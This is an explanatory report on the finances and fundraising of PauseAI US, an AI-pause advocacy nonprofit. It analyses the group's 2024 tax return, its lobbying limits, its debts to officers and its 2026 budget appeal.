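Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, does not seem to have explained its decision publicly, and it is unclear whether Elmore ever formally applied. Dickens believed that Open Philanthropy preferred respectable groups that played down the risk of extinction and did not work against AI companies. Either his explanation or Elmore's could fit the word "political", but only hers implies bad faith, and she did not give evidence of the funder's motives.

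The foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was Open Philanthropy's main source of money. His $480,000 for PauseAI Global, recommended through SFF in 2026, suggests that he was not against funding a pause campaign by then, but it does not show what Open Philanthropy thought in 2023.

### The appeal for 2026

PauseAI US could have entered the next Donation Election as a charity in its own right, but Elmore kept it out, mainly because her father was dying and she did not have time. She explained this in an undated EA Forum post that also appealed for money. The EA Forum's *Donation Election (2025)* (2025) dates that election to November and December 2025. Elmore calls it this year's election and looks ahead to results in 2026, so she most likely wrote the post in December 2025.

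She gave a projected budget of $440,000 for "this year" and a goal of raising $1 million in 2026. "This year" almost certainly means 2026, because she compared the budget with the previous year's and said that the groundwork laid in 2025 would make the money go further. The budget was about 50% higher than the one in the 2024 appeal, although PauseAI US still had three employees. The full $1 million would have covered the budget and left $560,000 for reserves and new staff.

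Elmore no longer thought it worth her time to persuade effective altruists, whom she accused of being too close to the AI industry. One reader replied that her post would drive away people who were still deciding whether to support her, while another thought its bluntness would attract people disillusioned with the movement. Elmore also denied that PauseAI US was struggling for money and said that its many funders included FLI and SFF.

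Elmore's post contradicts Dickens, who had written in November 2025 that no grantmaker supported the group. She was probably right about the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which lists a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US for raising public awareness and building community engagement on a page published in May 2026. The page does not give the grant's date, but if this was the support Elmore had in mind, FLI had agreed to it by the time of her post. The grant would cover 45% of the $440,000 budget. When she named SFF, she may have meant the 2024 speculation grants.

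PauseAI US does not seem to have published how much it raised toward the $1 million it sought. It has also stopped working with Manifund because it objected to a hiring decision, so that platform's ledger no longer publicly records donations to the group.

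## What does PauseAI US's tax return show?

PauseAI US received $288,319 in 2024 and spent $249,095, according to its first Form 990, which the nonprofit database Siviq reproduces. It ended the year with $113,534 in cash, and $39,224 in net assets after subtracting what it owed. Its finances were weaker than these figures make them look. About a third of the year's income came from a November appeal in which it told donors that its money was about to run out, and the return lists debts to officers worth more than half of the cash.

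PauseAI US's income consisted of $287,997 in contributions and $322 in investment income and miscellaneous revenue. No outside accountant audited or reviewed the accounts, so the figures depend on the organization's own bookkeeping.

### Where the money went

| Spending in 2024 | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | $145,830 | 58.5% |
| of which education | $68,453 | 27.5% |
| of which volunteers and community | $55,625 | 22.3% |
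| of which lobbying | $21,752 | 8.7% |
| Management | $64,038 | 25.7% |
| Fundraising | $39,227 | 15.7% |
| Total | $249,095 | 100% |

Education here means teaching the public and elected officials about the risks of AI and the case for a pause. The return doesn't list protests separately. PauseAI US calls them the core of its volunteer organising, so it probably counted most of their cost under volunteers and community.

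Staff cost $206,554, or 83% of all spending. Wages were $185,810, payroll tax $17,611 and benefits $3,133. The return lists three employees, which gives an average wage of about $62,000, but at least one, the operations director Lee Green, joined only in the autumn. Apart from staff, PauseAI US spent $5,510 on its programmes, mostly on outside services, travel and advertising, so its protests and workshops evidently cost very little beyond the time of the people who ran them.

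The split between programmes and management depends partly on bookkeeping choices. PauseAI US put 12% of its wages under management, but 62% of its payroll tax. If it had divided the tax the same way as the wages, programmes would have made up 61.5% of spending and management 22.2%. Management's share would still be large, which is unsurprising for an organisation in its first year. Accounting cost $19,138, more than any other item except staff.

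PauseAI US spent about 14 cents on fundraising for every dollar of contributions. Most of this was staff time. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore said that she was the only fundraiser and also ran the organisation.

The return suggests that the $24,000 for operations in the 2025 budget was too low, though Elmore had thought it might be too high. According to Manifund's *PauseAI US 2025 through Q2*, that amount had to cover payroll tax and bookkeeping, among other things, but payroll tax and accounting alone had cost $36,749 in 2024. Accounting may have become cheaper once the startup work was over, but at the 2024 rate of about 9.5% of wages, payroll tax on the planned $260,000 of salaries would have used up the whole $24,000.

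The return lists five unpaid board members: Dillon Bowen (president), Tyler Johnston (treasurer), Joep Meindertsma (secretary), Alyssa Vance and Jonah Sachs. This is why Lucido Data, another database of filings, lists no paid executives for PauseAI US. Staff pay appears on a separate line for other salaries and wages, which would include Elmore's salary as executive director. Nobody received more than $100,000.

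PauseAI US reported no grants to other organisations, in the US or abroad, so it gave none of this money to PauseAI Global. However, the descriptions of its three programmes list $62,823 in grants. This is probably a mistake, because the itemised costs add up to the full $249,095 without them. Whoever filled in the form may have entered grants that PauseAI US had received for this work.

### Was the lobbying within the legal limit?

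Elmore had requested the h election for PauseAI US. Under this election, a charity that spends up to $500,000 a year on its exempt purpose may spend 20% of that on lobbying, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. For PauseAI US, which spent $249,095 on its exempt purpose in 2024, the limit would be $49,819. It reported spending $21,752 on lobbying, less than half the limit.

This result does not depend much on how the spending is counted. The IRS does not count the costs of a separate fundraising unit or an outside fundraiser as spending on the exempt purpose, which would lower the limit, but PauseAI US does not seem to have had either. Removing all of its fundraising costs would still leave a limit of about $42,000. The reported lobbying might be too low, because it is supposed to include a share of overheads. Adding 15% of management costs, in line with lobbying's share of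 programme spending, would raise the total to about $31,300.

A lower limit applies to grassroots lobbying, which means trying to influence legislation through the public. The Internal Revenue Code sets this at a quarter of the overall limit, or $12,455 for PauseAI US in 2024. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990) (2025)* (2025) explain that a message to the public generally counts only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and encourages people to act. A workshop that helped people write to California's legislature about SB 1047, an AI safety bill, would therefore probably count, but a protest that called for a pause without mentioning a specific proposal would not.

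PauseAI US did both direct and grassroots lobbying, but its tax return combines them in a single figure of $21,752. Felix De Simone's meetings with congressional staff were direct lobbying if they discussed specific legislation. PauseAI US also ran workshops and published material asking people to contact their representatives. To stay within the grassroots limit, it must have spent at least $9,297 of the total on direct lobbying. That is plausible given how many meetings De Simone held, but it can't be confirmed from the return.

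PauseAI US answered yes to the question about lobbying, so it had to attach Schedule C to its return. The IRS's *Schedule C (Form 990)* (2024) lists grassroots lobbying separately from total lobbying. The completed schedule does not seem to be available online, and Siviq's copy of the return does not include it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the organisation and the IRS must both make the schedule available to the public, so anyone can request it.

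Even if all $21,752 had been spent on grassroots lobbying, PauseAI US would have owed only about $2,300, a 25% tax on the $9,297 above the grassroots limit. It would risk losing its tax exemption only if its lobbying averaged more than 150% of either limit over four years.

The grassroots limit may matter more as PauseAI US grows, because it applies to work such as the letter-writing campaigns that Michael Dickens valued. On its 2025 budget of roughly $295,000, PauseAI US could spend only about $15,000 on grassroots lobbying, or two months of an average salary. Some appeals to regular volunteers might fall under the higher limit for direct lobbying, because the IRS counts a message as direct lobbying if it asks only an organisation's own members to contact legislators.

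### How much did the late-2024 appeal matter?

The $100,000 from the appeal, which Grantable's *Manifold for Charity Inc* dates to 2024, was 35% of PauseAI US's revenue for the year. Without it, revenue would have been about $188,000, or $61,000 less than spending. Losing only Greg Colbourn's $90,000 would also have turned the year's surplus into a deficit.

The $100,000 mattered even more to PauseAI US's cash balance. Without it, the group would have ended 2024 with about $13,500 in cash, enough for less than three weeks at that year's rate of spending. This strongly supports Elmore's November warning to donors.

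This also makes the $39,224 surplus a little misleading. Donors gave the $100,000 to pay for the first half of 2025, but PauseAI US seems to have counted it as income when it arrived. If the grant is counted in 2025 instead, PauseAI US ran a deficit in 2024.

The last $5,850 of the grant may belong to 2025. Manifund's ledger shows that PauseAI US withdrew $94,150 first and $5,850 later, but it gives only approximate dates, so the second withdrawal could have been in December or January. PauseAI US's return lists no grants still owed to it at the end of the year, so if the money arrived in January, the group probably left it out of its 2024 revenue. Revenue without the appeal would then have been about $194,000, still $55,000 below spending.

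The databases do not resolve this. Kindora's *Manifold for Charity* dates the whole $100,000 to 2025, but its list of grants and totals for Manifund match those Grantable gives for 2024, so both profiles seem to describe the same filing. Manifund's financial year may cover parts of both calendar years, which would explain the different dates. PauseAI US's bank balance is better evidence, because the organization could hardly have had $113,534 at the end of December unless most of the appeal money had already arrived.

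The two withdrawals add up to the full $100,000, so Manifund seems to have collected its 5% fee separately. The fee is probably part of the $11,633 that PauseAI US recorded as bank and transaction fees, since the return includes a note about paying fiscal sponsors a percentage of donations.

### Who was owed $64,676?

PauseAI US had $79,240 in liabilities at the end of 2024, equal to two thirds of its assets. According to Siviq, that ratio is higher than those of 91% of similar nonprofits. Of the liabilities, $64,676 was listed as loans from officers, and the rest was ordinary bills and payroll tax.

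This was most likely the back pay Elmore had mentioned during the 2024 appeal. The sum is about three quarters of the average salary in the 2025 budget, which is plausible for pay that had built up over many months. The form uses the same line for loans and other debts to officers and founders, so an entry there doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lent PauseAI US money.

This is still an inference, because the return does not name the creditor. PauseAI US also answered no to a question about outstanding loans, which seems to conflict with the $64,676. Whoever filled in the form may not have counted unpaid wages as a loan, but the answer could just as easily be an error.

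PauseAI US uses accrual accounting, which records a cost when an organisation incurs it, even if it pays later. If the debt was back pay, the $206,554 in staff costs for 2024 would include up to $64,676 that PauseAI US had not yet paid, leaving about $142,000 that it had paid. Some of the unpaid amount could be for work that Elmore did in 2023, since the balance sheet starts at zero and the new organisation had no earlier accounts to record it in.

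At the 2025 budget's rate of spending, $113,534 would last about four and a half months, until the middle of May. If PauseAI US had first paid everything it owed, the remainder would have lasted less than two months. Elmore had said only that she might claim some of her back pay one day, so she was probably in no hurry to collect it. Leaving it uncollected may have helped the organisation more than any gift except Colbourn's.

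### The missing donors and the next return

The public version of a Form 990 generally leaves out donors' names (Congressional Research Service, 2010), so it is unclear who gave the $188,000 that did not come through the Manifund appeal. Some was presumably the speculation grants Elmore had mentioned, and some may have come from Dickens. The return reports only totals for the year, so it does not show what any particular protest or campaign cost.

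PauseAI US's 2025 return does not seem to be public yet. In August 2026, the latest return on Lucido Data was still the one for 2024. A charity whose financial year ends in December normally has until mid-May to file, or mid-November with an extension, and databases can take months to add a new return.

The 2025 return, once published, will be a good way to check the budget of about $295,000 in the 2024 appeal. It should also show whether PauseAI US paid off the $64,676, and perhaps whether it received the $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute in 2025.

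It will be less useful for judging the $440,000 budget, which is probably for 2026 and is 77% more than PauseAI US spent in 2024. If staff again made up 83% of spending, each of the three employees would cost about $122,000 a year, including payroll tax and benefits. So PauseAI US was probably planning to hire, raise salaries or spend much more on other things. The 2026 return, due in May 2027, should show which it did.
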